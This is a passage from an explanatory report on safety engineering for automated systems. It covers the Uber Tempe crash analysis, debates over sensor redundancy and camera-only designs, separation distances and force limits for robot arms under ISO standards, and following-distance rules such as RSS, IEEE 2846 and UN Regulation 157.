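| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
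| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software reclassified the object, it ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting a new path. It treated an unknown object as stationary and assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. Neither assumption fitted a woman walking across the road. Her successive positions would have shown her moving towards the car's lane however she was classified, but the software never kept them long enough to use them.

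A correct prediction 3.9 s before impact would have prevented the crash. The car was then 74 m from the point of impact and travelling at about 44 mph. With a half-second response and the software's maximum braking of 7 m/s², it needed 38 m to stop, or about 51 m after accounting for the software's limit on how quickly braking could build up.

When the software finally predicted a collision, 1.2 s before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had introduced this delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During the delay, the software was supposed to verify the hazard while the human operator took over, but it gave her no alert, and she was looking down. Because full braking could no longer prevent the collision, the software then began to slow the car only gradually. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

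If the car had started braking at 7 m/s² immediately, it would have hit her at about 18 mph, or at about 35 mph with the software's own limit on how quickly braking could build up. So removing the one-second delay alone would have changed rather little. The software had already lost most of the opportunity to brake because it kept discarding her track.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's track when its class changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only make a crash less severe. The equivalent design for the shuttle stores an object's position and velocity separately from its class. A new class may change the forecast, but it must not delete the measurements. While the class is uncertain, the shuttle should plan for every plausible one, including a pedestrian who keeps crossing.

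### When a blocked view displaces an instruction

Waymo's 2026 hand-signal recall, number 26E087, involved software that dropped an officer's instruction when its view was blocked. This is another memory problem, but here the software has to remember a command.

Suppose a police officer at a junction signals the shuttle to stop while the traffic light is green. A van then passes between the shuttle and the officer, hiding the officer for two seconds. The camera can still see the light clearly, so software that uses only current observations would detect only the green light and drive into the junction, even though no sensor has failed and the officer has not changed the instruction.

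While the officer is hidden, the shuttle should treat the officer's status as unknown and keep the instruction in force. It may drop the instruction when it sees the officer wave it on. If the view stays blocked, the shuttle can wait and then ask a remote operator for help. A simple timeout that returns priority to the traffic light would only delay the same error. This rule can leave the shuttle waiting unnecessarily if the officer walks away behind the van, but a shuttle stopped at a junction has time to resolve that.

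### Merging data, separating channels or using cameras alone

Designers disagree about whether to compare sensors at all. One approach merges the raw data from all sensors before any software decides whether an obstacle is there. Its advantage is that weak evidence can add up. Suppose that the odds of a person being at some spot are 1 to 1,000, that a faint shape in the image multiplies those odds by 20, and that a few lidar returns together do the same. Either one alone raises the probability to about 2%, but both together, if they are independent, raise it to 29%. A merged detector that ignored anything below 10% would therefore detect a person whom two separate detectors with the same threshold would miss.

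The disadvantage of a merged network is that it is a single component. If training leaves it unable to detect people in wheelchairs, there is no separate detector's output to compare with its own. It can also learn to depend so heavily on one sensor that it performs badly when that sensor fails, and the team can't tell this from results obtained with all sensors working.

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and automated driving systems, favours separate channels. Its True Redundancy design builds one model of the surroundings from cameras and another from radar and lidar, partly because this makes testing easier. If each channel failed dangerously in one hour out of 10,000 and the failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. A company can feasibly test each channel for 10,000 hours but can't easily test the whole system for 100 million.

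That calculation depends heavily on the channels failing independently. If just 1% of each channel's failures were shared, both would fail together about once in a million hours, a hundred times as often. When the channels disagree, designers still have to choose whether the vehicle should brake on either report or wait for both. The benefit can also be lost if one channel is switched off, as happened with the Tempe car. Uber built it on a Volvo whose factory-fitted systems for avoiding pedestrians were designed to deactivate whenever Uber's system was being tested.

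Tesla uses cameras alone. In August 2025, Musk wrote on X that "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention". He asked which sensor should take precedence when they disagree, and argued that the ambiguity increases risk. He said that Tesla had turned off the radars in its cars to improve safety.

There is a serious argument for this claim. Under the "both" rule in the table above, adding a second detector nearly doubles the share of missed obstacles. Under the "either" rule, it doubles the false alarms, and engineers trying to reduce them may add a delay or raise the threshold, which also suppresses correct warnings. Uber did something like this in Tempe, on a car with cameras, radar and lidar. An older automotive radar, which has trouble telling a bridge from a stopped lorry, could plausibly make a good camera system worse. A company that uses one kind of sensor can also put all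 its engineering effort into it.

But this is mainly an argument against poor rules for combining sensors. A designer who adds a lidar can ignore it in situations where tests show that it makes the result worse, so with good rules it shouldn't reduce safety. Removing a sensor also doesn't settle which one was right. If the camera misses a pedestrian whom a lidar would have detected, a camera-only car has no disagreement to resolve, but it still hits her. Boeing's original MCAS had no disagreement to resolve either, because it used only one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, and faulty readings from that sensor contributed to two fatal crashes.

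Musk also said sensor contention was why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways. Waymo, which uses cameras, radar and lidar, opened freeway trips to the public less than three months later.

Few direct comparisons exist, and their results conflict. In March 2025, the YouTube presenter Mark Rober drove a Tesla on Autopilot and a car with lidar towards a child-sized dummy. The Tesla hit the dummy in artificial fog and in heavy artificial rain, while the lidar car stopped. The demonstration used one car of each kind, the lidar's maker took part, and Rober did not use Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving. In July 2025, the Chinese car site Dongchedi published tests of driver-assistance systems in dangerous motorway situations. Two Tesla models did best, passing five of six scenarios and outperforming several cars with lidar.

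These results are compatible. Dongchedi tested complete products, and good software with cameras can beat poor software with more sensors. Rober's fog and rain reduced what the cameras could see, and a different kind of sensor should help most in those conditions. NHTSA's 2026 findings on Tesla's low-visibility crashes concern the same weakness, but they include no crash rate for comparable cars with lidar. Crash counts for whole fleets can't isolate the effect of the sensors either, because Waymo and Tesla also differ in their maps, streets, software and human supervision.

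The best comparison would keep the vehicle and software effort the same and change only the sensors. The 2024 valet-parking study came closer to this than the road tests did. In that study, lidar doubled the safe speed for a crossing pedestrian but made little difference for a turning vehicle. The case for a second kind of sensor seems strong for a driverless shuttle that has to run in fog and at dusk, but it is weaker for a car that a human supervises in clear weather. In both cases, a bad rule for handling disagreements between the sensors could waste the benefit.

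### From logging a disagreement to stopping

The team has to fix the responses in advance, because the learned controller should not decide for itself how much a disagreement matters. For the shuttle they might look like this:

| What the checks find | Response |
|---|---|
| A difference within normal errors | Log it and use the combined estimate |
| One reading fails the test, then the next ones pass | Log it, discard that reading and continue from the prediction |
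| The class is uncertain but the position is not | Keep the track and plan for every plausible class |
| One sensor reports an obstacle that the other should also detect | Slow while distance remains; brake fully once the obstacle is within stopping distance plus margin |
| One sensor fails repeatedly and the software can identify it | Exclude it, reduce the trusted detection range and slow to match |
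| Sensors conflict repeatedly and nothing shows which is wrong | Use only the range that would be safe whichever is wrong; if there is none, stop |
| No sensor combination gives a trusted range | Stop |

Logging the differences between sensors is useful even when the shuttle keeps driving. If the camera and lidar differ by 0.1 m in January and 0.4 m in March, every comparison may pass even though a bracket is probably working loose. A technician who sees the trend can fix the bracket before the difference becomes dangerous.

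Suppose that the lidar fails repeatedly at dusk. The software excludes it, and tests have shown that the camera alone reliably detects a pedestrian in dark clothing only up to 12 m. After the 2 m margin, 10 m remain for responding and braking. The highest permissible speed is

$$v = 4\left(\sqrt{0.5^2 + \frac{2 \times 10}{4}} - 0.5\right) \approx 7.2\ \text{m/s}$$

or about 26 km/h. The exact figure is 25.8 km/h, so the team would set the limit at 25. If the software also needs an additional half-second of camera images to confirm a detection, the response time rises to 1 s and the limit falls to about 20 km/h.

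Including its normal response time, the shuttle covers about 15 m while slowing from 40 to 26 km/h under full braking, and about 30 m at a gentle 1.5 m/s². If the lidar was reliable until it failed, the shuttle has recently checked the first 23 m of road, so full braking slows it to 26 km/h within that stretch but gentle braking does not. Someone could still step into the stretch in the meantime. If the lidar may have been wrong for some time before the test detected the fault, the earlier check can't be relied on and the shuttle should brake as hard as it safely can.

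A sensor that starts working again may still be faulty. A loose connector, for example, can fail on every bump and work perfectly in between. If the software restored the lidar after each good second, the shuttle would keep speeding up just before the next failure. Boeing's revised software leaves MCAS off for the rest of the flight after a lasting disagreement between sensors. The shuttle could likewise ignore the lidar until a technician has checked it, but use it again sooner if the cause has clearly gone, such as a splash that the lens washer has removed.

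Some disagreements leave no safe speed. If the camera shows a clear street and the lidar shows a wall across it 5 m away, and no other evidence favours either one, the shuttle has to brake for the wall. It should then stay stopped until a person or another sensor resolves the conflict. Choosing a fallback includes deciding where the shuttle should stop. The team can check the whole table by feeding false readings into the software during testing.

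## Setting distances between robots and people

A worker may reach towards a robot arm on a production line every few seconds, so the arm is less able than a shuttle to stop and wait until its sensors agree. The example cell is an invented workstation where an arm places parts on a bench at up to 1.0 m/s and a worker walks up to collect them. The designer can make the arm stop when the worker enters the area, slow down as the worker approaches, or move gently enough that a collision would not injure anyone.

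### Stopping, slowing or allowing contact

Stopping a robot arm when someone enters its area requires only a sensor that detects whether a person is there. This method suits a cell that people enter a few times per shift, for example to clear a jam. If a worker collects a part every minute, the arm loses time on every visit.

With speed and separation monitoring, a robot arm's speed limit falls as the nearest person approaches, and the arm stops before the person can touch it. According to The Robot Report, ordinary industrial robots can work this way, with fewer restrictions on speed, load and tools than if contact were allowed. But the cell needs more floor space and a distance sensor.

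Power and force limiting lets a moving arm touch a person if the force and pressure stay below set limits. A worker and a moving arm can then handle the same part, but the arm has to be slow and usually light. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* favours adding sensors to a conventional robot instead, because collaborative robots cost 50% to over 100% more and repeat their movements less precisely. It also notes that slowing the robot works well where people are often just walking past.

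Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, measured how much time a robot arm loses when it is limited to a speed safe for contact. Their arm tightened three screws on an engine block while a worker did other tasks there. It needed 35.1 s when it always moved at a contact-safe speed, and 27.0 s when a laser scanner allowed full speed whenever nobody was near. Many cells could combine the two methods this way, running the arm fast while the worker is away and slowing it to a contact-safe speed before the worker arrives.

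### The current standards

ISO (2016) first set out detailed rules for these methods in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that also covers hand guiding, in which a worker leads the arm directly. ISO (2025) then moved most of the requirements into the second edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot applications and cells. Its clause 5.14.5 covers speed and separation monitoring, and clause 5.14.6 covers power and force limiting.

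Annex L of ISO 10218-2, which covers separation distance, is normative, meaning a robot cell has to follow it to comply. Annexes M and N, on contact limits and how to validate them, are informative, meaning they offer guidance. ISO still lists ISO/TS 15066 as published but marked it for revision in June 2025, so a team designing a new cell should work from ISO 10218-2.

The distance also depends on ISO 13855, the standard for positioning protective devices according to how fast people approach. ISO 10218-2 cites the 2010 edition by date, so that edition applies to robot cells even if a later one exists. If no sensor measures the person's speed, Bricher and Müller assume 1.6 m/s at separation distances above 0.5 m and 2.0 m/s below that. The higher figure makes sense at close range because a reaching hand can move faster than a walking body.

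### The separation distance, term by term

Suppose the worker is walking straight towards the arm. The arm's stopping distance has the same two parts as the shuttle's, but the worker also keeps walking until the arm has stopped. The protective separation distance has to cover all of this movement, plus allowances for what the sensors can get wrong. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* gives the ISO/TS 15066 formula as

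$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

A person walking at constant speed $v_h$ travels $S_h = v_h(T_r+T_s)$ before the robot stops, where $T_r$ is the response time and $T_s$ is the stopping time. A robot moving at speed $v_r$ travels $S_r = v_r T_r$ before it starts braking. The example cell has a response time of 0.1 s and a stopping time of 0.3 s.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
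|---|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | Person's travel during response and stopping | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| $S_r$ | Robot's travel during response | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| $S_s$ | Robot's stopping distance | From stopping tests | 0.15 m |
| $C$ | Intrusion before the sensor reacts | From the sensor's resolution | 0.20 m |
| $Z_d$ | Error in the person's position | From sensor tests | 0.05 m |
| $Z_r$ | Error in the robot's position | From robot tests | 0.01 m |
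| $S_p$ | Protective separation distance | Sum | 1.15 m |

The worker's own walking accounts for more than half of the total.

The intrusion allowance $C$ is the distance a body part can move past the sensor's boundary before the sensor reacts. For light beams, ISO 13855 sets it at $8(d-14)$ mm, where $d$ is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the device reliably detects. The cell's allowance of 0.20 m corresponds to $d = 39$ mm.

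A scanner near the floor detects a worker's legs, but an outstretched hand may already be much closer to the robot arm. In *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (2012), Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute, allowed 0.9 m around the centre of the person. Using that allowance would raise the example cell's distance to 1.85 m, so a team must choose the sensor and its mounting height before fixing the floor plan.

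*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* treats the robot's position error, $Z_r$, as negligible, at typically 0.1 mm. That figure is the arm's repeatability, which is how precisely it returns to the same point. Bricher and Müller's arm had the same repeatability, but their software's estimate of the tool position was off by 7 to 11 mm on average in each direction. The cell's value of 0.01 m for $Z_r$ is therefore about right.

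The assumed walking speed of 1.6 m/s (5.8 km/h) is a brisk walk. A worker running at 3 m/s would cover 1.2 m before the arm stopped, and the arm would cover another 0.25 m. The total of 1.45 m exceeds the 1.15 m available, so the distance protects only people who walk. The ISO 10218 series applies only to workplaces where the people allowed near the robot are working adults, and an employer can at least forbid them to run.

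Some laboratory studies assume that people move even more slowly. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes 0.8 m/s because of the size of its workspace. At 1.6 m/s, its separation distance would be 0.18 m longer, so in a factory the robot would probably spend more time too close to people than the paper reports.

### What a slower response costs

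If the team replaces the cell's fast sensor with a learned detector that raises the response time to 0.3 s, the worker's travel grows to 0.96 m and the robot's to 0.30 m. The separation distance becomes 1.67 m, and the floor area within that distance of a point more than doubles, from 4.2 to 8.8 m². Each additional tenth of a second of response time adds 0.26 m to the separation distance, because both the worker and the arm keep moving.

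The arm can also keep working at a shorter distance by moving more slowly. Let $a$ be its braking deceleration, here 3.3 m/s², and $A$ the sum of the three allowances. Solving the formula for the robot's speed gives the highest permissible speed at a distance $S$:

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (aT_r)^2 + 2a(S-A)} - aT_r - v_h$$

*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) likewise derives a speed limit from the current distance. For the example cell, rounded down, the limits are:

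| Distance to the worker | Response 0.1 s | Response 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.67 m | 1.0 m/s (the arm's maximum) | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.15 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.48 m/s |
| 0.80 m | 0.57 m/s | 0.07 m/s |
| 0.60 m | 0.28 m/s | 0 |
| 0.45 m | 0 | 0 |

The arm has to stand still when the worker is within about 0.46 m with the faster sensor, or 0.74 m with the slower one. These distances apply however slowly the arm moves, so if a worker needs to touch a part while the arm is moving it, the arm also needs force limits.

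### NIST's tests with a mannequin

Szabo and colleagues tested an early version of the formula on an arm hanging from an overhead rail. Two laser scanners about 0.4 m above the floor tracked moving objects while the researchers pushed a mannequin on a rolling platform towards the arm. Infrared cameras recorded both positions separately, with a maximum error of 5.3 cm. A test failed if the arm was still moving when the mannequin's centre came within 1.15 m of the gripper, the sum of the 0.9 m zone around the mannequin and 0.25 m around the arm.

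The system stopped the arm in time in all four approaches when the arm moved at 0.5 m/s and the system assumed a fixed walking speed of 2.0 m/s. When it used the mannequin's measured speed instead, it also stopped the arm in time at arm speeds of 0.5 and 1.0 m/s. At an arm speed of 2.0 m/s, the arm had not fully stopped when the mannequin reached the limit.

Szabo and colleagues suggest that errors in the mannequin's position caused the overshoot, but a calculation error is another possible cause. They define the allowance $C$ as the whole 1.15 m, but their worked calculation for the 0.5 m/s trial adds only 0.9 m, which gives 2.15 m instead of 2.40 m. If the software made the same omission, it stopped the arm 0.25 m too late in every trial, but the slower trials had enough slack that the error did not show.

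The tests also show how to measure response time without access to the robot controller's internals. The researchers ran the arm past a beam sensor that reacts in 0.3 ms, recorded where it stopped, and repeated the runs with the laser scanners. They then divided the extra travel by the arm's speed. Detection took 0.251 s and the arm's reaction took 0.113 s, so detection accounted for roughly two thirds of the delay. The researchers had not tried to speed up their data links and warned that real applications could not accept delays this long.

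### Measurements with learned detectors

Bricher and Müller used a depth camera and four kinds of neural network to find the worker. One network drew a box around the body, one traced its outline, one located the joints, and one outlined each body part separately. The last two let the robot arm use a different speed limit for each part of the body.

| Method | Worst latency | Worker's walk in that time | Depth error allowed for | Cycle time |
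|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the body | 370 ms | 0.59 m | 0.40 m | 24.8 s |
| Outline of the body | 559 ms | 0.89 m | 0.33 m | 25.6 s |
| Joints | 305 ms | 0.49 m | 0.21 m | 22.8 s |
| Outline of each body part | 812 ms | 1.30 m | 0.15 m | 22.8 s |
| Laser scanner | not reported | not reported | not reported | 27.0 s |
| Contact-safe speed throughout | none | none | none | 35.1 s |

The latencies include the time the arm took to slow down. Even so, a response time of 0.3 s looks realistic for a learned detector on this hardware. The networks and the graphics card were several years old when the paper appeared, so newer ones should be faster. Position errors also affect the separation distance, which would grow from 1.67 to 1.83 m if the example cell used the joint detector's depth error of 0.21 m instead of 0.05 m.

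The best networks cut the cycle time by about 15% compared with the laser scanner, but this gain is probably overstated. The standard formula includes the robot's travel during the whole response time, while Bricher and Müller counted only 5 mm, for the few milliseconds it takes to read the joint angles. At its top speed of 1.6 m/s, their arm could move up to 1.3 m during the slowest network's latency. With that travel included, the arm would have had to slow down earlier, losing some of the time it saved. The experiment also had only one worker and one task, with ten repetitions per method.

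Missed people are a more serious problem than slow detection. Bricher and Müller counted a detection as failed when the network gave no position or one outside 0.5 to 8 m. The network that draws a box did not find the worker in certain poses, and the joint detector had trouble with partly hidden body parts. Waiting for another image doesn't help if the worker stays crouched behind an engine block.

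### Why a neural detector is not yet a safety function

For machinery, ISO 13849-1 expresses the reliability of a safety function as a performance level. The level depends on the circuit's structure, the mean time to a dangerous failure, the share of faults that self-tests find, and precautions against common-cause failure, according to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). Bricher and Müller say that the response time must be a validated worst case that allows for hardware faults and communication delays. They measured each network for 300 seconds and state that their system is neither certified nor ready for deployment.

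Better hardware and longer timing tests would solve only part of the problem, because a neural detector can miss a crouching worker even when every component works perfectly. Performance level d, a common requirement for robot safeguards, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that dangerous misses stay below that rate, the team would need about three million hours without one, or some 340 years with a single camera. A hundred cells could collect those hours in under four years, but the team would have to restart the count each time it retrained the network.

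Certified laser scanners measure the distance to whatever reflects their light, so they don't need to recognise people. When anything large enough enters the protective field, they switch off the signal that allows the robot to move. The manufacturer guarantees the size of the smallest object the scanner can detect and its maximum response time. The scanner also tests itself continuously and stops the robot if it finds a fault.

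The scanner stops the arm for a parts trolley as readily as for a person, and it monitors only a thin slice of the room. Set-up errors can also cause missed detections. NIST's tracker compared each scan with a stored background and ignored the places where fixed objects stood. If someone moved a cabinet without recording a new background, a person could walk undetected through the space where it had stood.

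A learned detector can still be useful if its errors cannot bring the arm closer to people. For example, it might be able to slow the arm earlier than the scanner would, but not speed it up. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) keep the detector out of the safety circuit in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*. Their camera records where people walk in a working cell over several shifts. Software then replays those paths against protective fields of different sizes and counts how often each field would have stopped the robot. A safety engineer reviews the recommended field before anyone installs it, and a certified scanner still protects people.

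The best field may be large, small or somewhere in between, depending partly on how often people pass. A large field lets the arm move fast but stops it for more passers-by, while a small field avoids some of those stops but forces the arm to move more slowly or brake harder. If each stop loses 6 s of work, a large field that causes 20 stops an hour loses 120 s. A smaller one that causes 8 stops loses 48 s, plus 36 s if the arm has to run 1% slower, for a total of 84 s. In a quiet corner, where the large field causes 4 stops an hour and the small one causes 2, the large field loses only 24 s, compared with 48 s for the small one with the same slowdown.

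Bajrami and colleagues tried the method in two cells in regular production. In the cell they describe in detail, the recommended field shrank from 1.744 to 1.435 m while still meeting the separation requirement at a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells, but confidentiality agreements prevented them from publishing the full data, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from the new fields. They could not recruit any other companies, because firms worried about data protection and changing an approved safety concept means repeating the risk assessment. For many operators, a gain of around 9% may not be worth repeating it.

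### Force and pressure limits

When an arm bumps into a person who is free to move back, the body absorbs energy somewhat like a spring. If $k$ is the stiffness of the body part and $F_{\max}$ the permitted force, the highest speed is

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_r} + \frac{1}{m_h}$$

where $m_r$ and $m_h$ are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. Take invented values of 200 N, a stiffness of 25,000 N/m, and masses of 10 kg and 40 kg. The limit is then 0.45 m/s. Doubling the robot's effective mass to 20 kg lowers it to 0.35 m/s.

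Clamping a hand against a bench is more dangerous than hitting a hand that can move away. Bricher and Müller used the limits for clamping and measured the force and pressure of their own arm at five speeds. They arrived at maximum speeds of 50 mm/s near the head and lower legs, 100 mm/s near the hands, arms and chest, and 200 mm/s near the thighs. At 50 mm/s, the example cell's arm would run at a twentieth of its normal speed. Engineers can't assume these speeds are safe on another machine, because they depend on the tool and the arm's position. ISO also warned in 2016 that it expected the force limits to change in future editions.

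Even a small, light robot is hazardous if it holds something sharp, as The Robot Report points out. A force of 100 N spread over 1 cm² of padding gives a pressure of 100 N/cm². The same force on a screwdriver tip of 2 mm² gives 5,000 N/cm², although the arm's force sensor reads the same in both cases. For this reason, ISO's 2025 standard does not use the term "collaborative robot". Only a complete application, including the tool, the workpiece and the task, can count as collaborative. A team that replaces a rubber gripper with a blade therefore has to assess the application again, even if the arm and its software stay the same.

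### Robots that move around

ISO 10218-2 covers an arm on a mobile platform but not the hazards of the platform's movement. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* names ISO 3691-4 as the standard for driverless industrial trucks and autonomous mobile robots. The same physics applies to vehicles, but they usually take much longer to stop than arms do.

Suppose the hospital's driverless laundry tug travels at 1.2 m/s and brakes at 1.0 m/s². With the example cell's response time and allowances, it needs 1.1 m to stop for a person standing still. For a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, the separation formula gives 3.2 m, because the person keeps walking for the 1.2 s that braking takes. If a full load halves the deceleration, the distance for the walking person grows to 5.8 m.

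A protective field that long would constantly stop the tug in a corridor. At 0.3 m/s, the unloaded tug needs a field of slightly under 1 m even when a person is walking toward it, so slowing down near people is usually more practical than enlarging the field. The team has to test the brakes with the heaviest permitted load on the steepest ramp. It also has to decide what happens when someone walks into the side of the tug, where a forward-facing sensor can't detect them.

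Mounting the scanner on the tug removes one source of error, because it measures the distance to a person directly, whereas a wall camera also requires the tug's exact position. But a moving scanner can't rely on a stored background, and every corner hides part of the corridor from it.

If the tug carries an arm, both can move towards the same person, so the team has to add their speeds. With the tug at 0.3 m/s and the arm at 1.0 m/s, the example cell's distance rises from 1.15 to 1.23 m, provided that both stop within 0.3 s. If the arm stops but the tug keeps rolling, the tug still carries the arm towards the person. The formula also assumes that a stopped machine is safe, which is false for a balancing robot that falls when its power is cut.

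## Setting distances between vehicles and other road users

The separation formula for robots assumes that a person keeps walking towards the machine, but a vehicle in traffic mostly follows others travelling in the same direction. Because the car ahead also needs some distance to stop, the gap can be shorter than the follower's own stopping distance. How much shorter depends on how hard the driver ahead might brake, which the follower can't know in advance.

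The gap also has to increase with speed. Under the assumptions used below, the example shuttle needs 2.9 m behind a car at 10 km/h and 16.4 m at 40 km/h. If it always kept a 3 m gap, it could hit a car that braked hard at full speed, while always keeping 16.4 m would hold up every slow queue.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) argues that some assumption about other people is unavoidable, because a car surrounded by traffic on a busy motorway cannot guarantee that nobody will hit it, whatever it does. The paper's model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), came out of Mobileye and is an interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. A vehicle that follows RSS should never cause a crash and should allow for reasonable mistakes by others. The model expresses five driving rules mathematically: don't hit anyone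 from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, be careful where the view is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

### The gap behind another vehicle

Suppose the shuttle and the car ahead are both travelling at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) when the car brakes at 8 m/s². In the worst case, the shuttle's learned controller is speeding up at that moment, at 2 m/s², and continues to do so for the whole response time of 0.5 s. The shuttle covers 5.56 m at its original speed plus 0.25 m because it is accelerating. It is then moving at 12.1 m/s, so braking at 4 m/s² takes another 18.33 m. The car ahead travels 7.72 m before it stops. In symbols, the gap must be at least

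$$d_{\min} = vt + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}t^2 + \frac{(v+a_{\text{acc}}t)^2}{2a} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b}$$

where $a_{\text{acc}}$ is the shuttle's possible acceleration, $a$ its guaranteed braking, $v_f$ the speed of the car ahead and $b$ the hardest braking assumed for that car. The result is 5.56 + 0.25 + 18.33 − 7.72 = 16.4 m. At that distance the bumpers would just touch, so with its usual 2 m margin the shuttle would keep 18.4 m.

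More than half of the 16.4 m comes from the response time. A shuttle that began braking at the same instant as the car ahead would need only 7.7 m, while one with a response time of 1 s would need 25.9 m. The acceleration allowance alone accounts for 3.2 m, and the team could remove most of that by adding a safety function that blocks acceleration whenever the gap is close to the limit.

RSS also specifies what the vehicle must do when the gap becomes too short. It may accelerate at no more than $a_{\text{acc}}$ during the response time, and then it must brake at a rate of at least $a$ until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that this prevents the vehicle from hitting the one in front. The vehicle starts at a safe distance, and every dangerous period ends safely or at a standstill, so the same argument applies to the next one. Each pair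 of vehicles can be treated separately, so in heavy traffic the software calculates a limit for every neighbour and applies the strictest.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeats the proof for following traffic with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, and then compiles the model into Python code for simulation. The proof holds only if the follower's guaranteed braking is weaker than the leader's hardest braking, an assumption that is easy to miss. Suppose a car that can brake at 8 m/s² follows a lorry that brakes at no more than 4 m/s², with the other values unchanged. The formula gives a gap of zero because the car would stop in a shorter distance than the lorry. But the two come closest while both are still moving, so the car needs a gap of 1.9 m. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating dangerous test scenarios, handles the same problem in its physical braking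 limit by calculating two lower bounds and using the larger.

### How much depends on the assumed braking

The table shows the shuttle's gap at 40 km/h, excluding the 2 m margin, for different assumptions about the car ahead. The last column gives the worst-case speed at which the shuttle would hit the car if the driver actually braked at 8 m/s².

| Assumed braking of the car ahead | Required gap | Impact speed if it brakes at 8 m/s² |
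|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8.7 m | 28 km/h |
| 5 m/s² | 11.8 m | 22 km/h |
| 6 m/s² | 13.9 m | 16 km/h |
| 8 m/s² | 16.4 m | no impact |
| 10 m/s² | 18.0 m | no impact |
| Stops instantly | 24.1 m | no impact |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe this as a choice between a sound model and a useful one. A high value for $b$ covers more of drivers' actual behavior but makes the vehicle very defensive, and an infinite value treats every car ahead as if it were standing still. They want regulators to set the values, since these define what a driver may assume about everyone else.

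At the shuttle's speed, cautious assumptions lengthen the gap fairly little. Assuming that the car ahead can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 m/s² adds 1.6 m, or about 0.14 s of travel, and assuming that it could stop instantly adds only 7.7 m. But that last figure, the car's braking distance, grows with the square of speed and reaches 56 m at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The dispute over assumed behaviour therefore matters much more on motorways than on the road to the hospital.

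### What IEEE 2846 leaves open

Standard 2846 from the engineering association IEEE, published in April 2022 (IEEE, 2022), sets out a minimum set of assumptions that any safety model for automated driving has to consider in several common driving situations, but it does not set their values. The assumptions concern what is "reasonably foreseeable", which the working group's slides define as technically possible and having a credible or measurable rate of occurrence.

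IEEE's January 2022 slides give these assumptions as symbols. For following another road user, the model must account for a maximum braking rate for the one in front. For driving alongside someone, it must account for a maximum sideways speed, sideways acceleration and response time. One company could set the maximum braking rate at 5 m/s² and another at 10 m/s², and their shuttles would follow at 11.8 m and 18.0 m respectively.

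There was some precedent for fixing a value. According to the slides, German rules on automated driving allow a vehicle to assume that those in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². For pedestrians, the working group's review of earlier research found speeds from an average of 1.5 m/s for walking to a maximum of 12.4 m/s for running, roughly the top speed of an Olympic sprinter. A vehicle that allowed for the maximum at every kerb would not be useful, so an engineer has to choose a value between those figures.

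IEEE (2024) then published a recommended practice, 3321, on identifying and validating values for a given place and situation, and the main standard was amended in 2025. In its slides, the working group calls IEEE 2846 the only framework for acceptable risk. That seems generous, because the values largely determine the risk. An assessor can still use the standard to ask a manufacturer for the value of each symbol and the evidence for it.

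### The following distance in Regulation 157

Regulators have set numbers for one kind of system. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping on roads that pedestrians and cyclists may not use and where a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic. The shuttle's streets don't qualify, but the rule is a good comparison. Up to 60 km/h, the minimum following distance is the vehicle's speed multiplied by a time gap that grows with speed:

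$$d_{\min} = v \times t_{\text{front}}$$

At 40 km/h, the UN's time gap is 1.4 s (15.6 m) for cars and vans and 2.0 s (22.2 m) for buses and lorries. The shuttle, with 4 m/s² brakes, needs 16.4 m, so it could not quite follow at the car distance. A car with the same response time and 5 m/s² brakes would need only 14.3 m, even behind a vehicle braking at 10 m/s². The UN's figure for cars therefore looks adequate for a car that responds this quickly and brakes this hard.

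In addition to a time gap, the regulation requires the system to avoid hitting a leading vehicle that brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in and left too little room. Above 60 km/h, each country's traffic rules set the minimum distance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an expert from Korea had already remarked during the February 2021 talks that traffic rules govern time gaps.

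### Passing and meeting other road users

The shuttle could never overtake a cyclist if it always had to keep its following distance. Under RSS, a situation therefore counts as dangerous only when the gap is too short both along the road and sideways. The sideways distance is large enough for both road users to veer towards each other during the response time, correct their course, and still have a small buffer between them.

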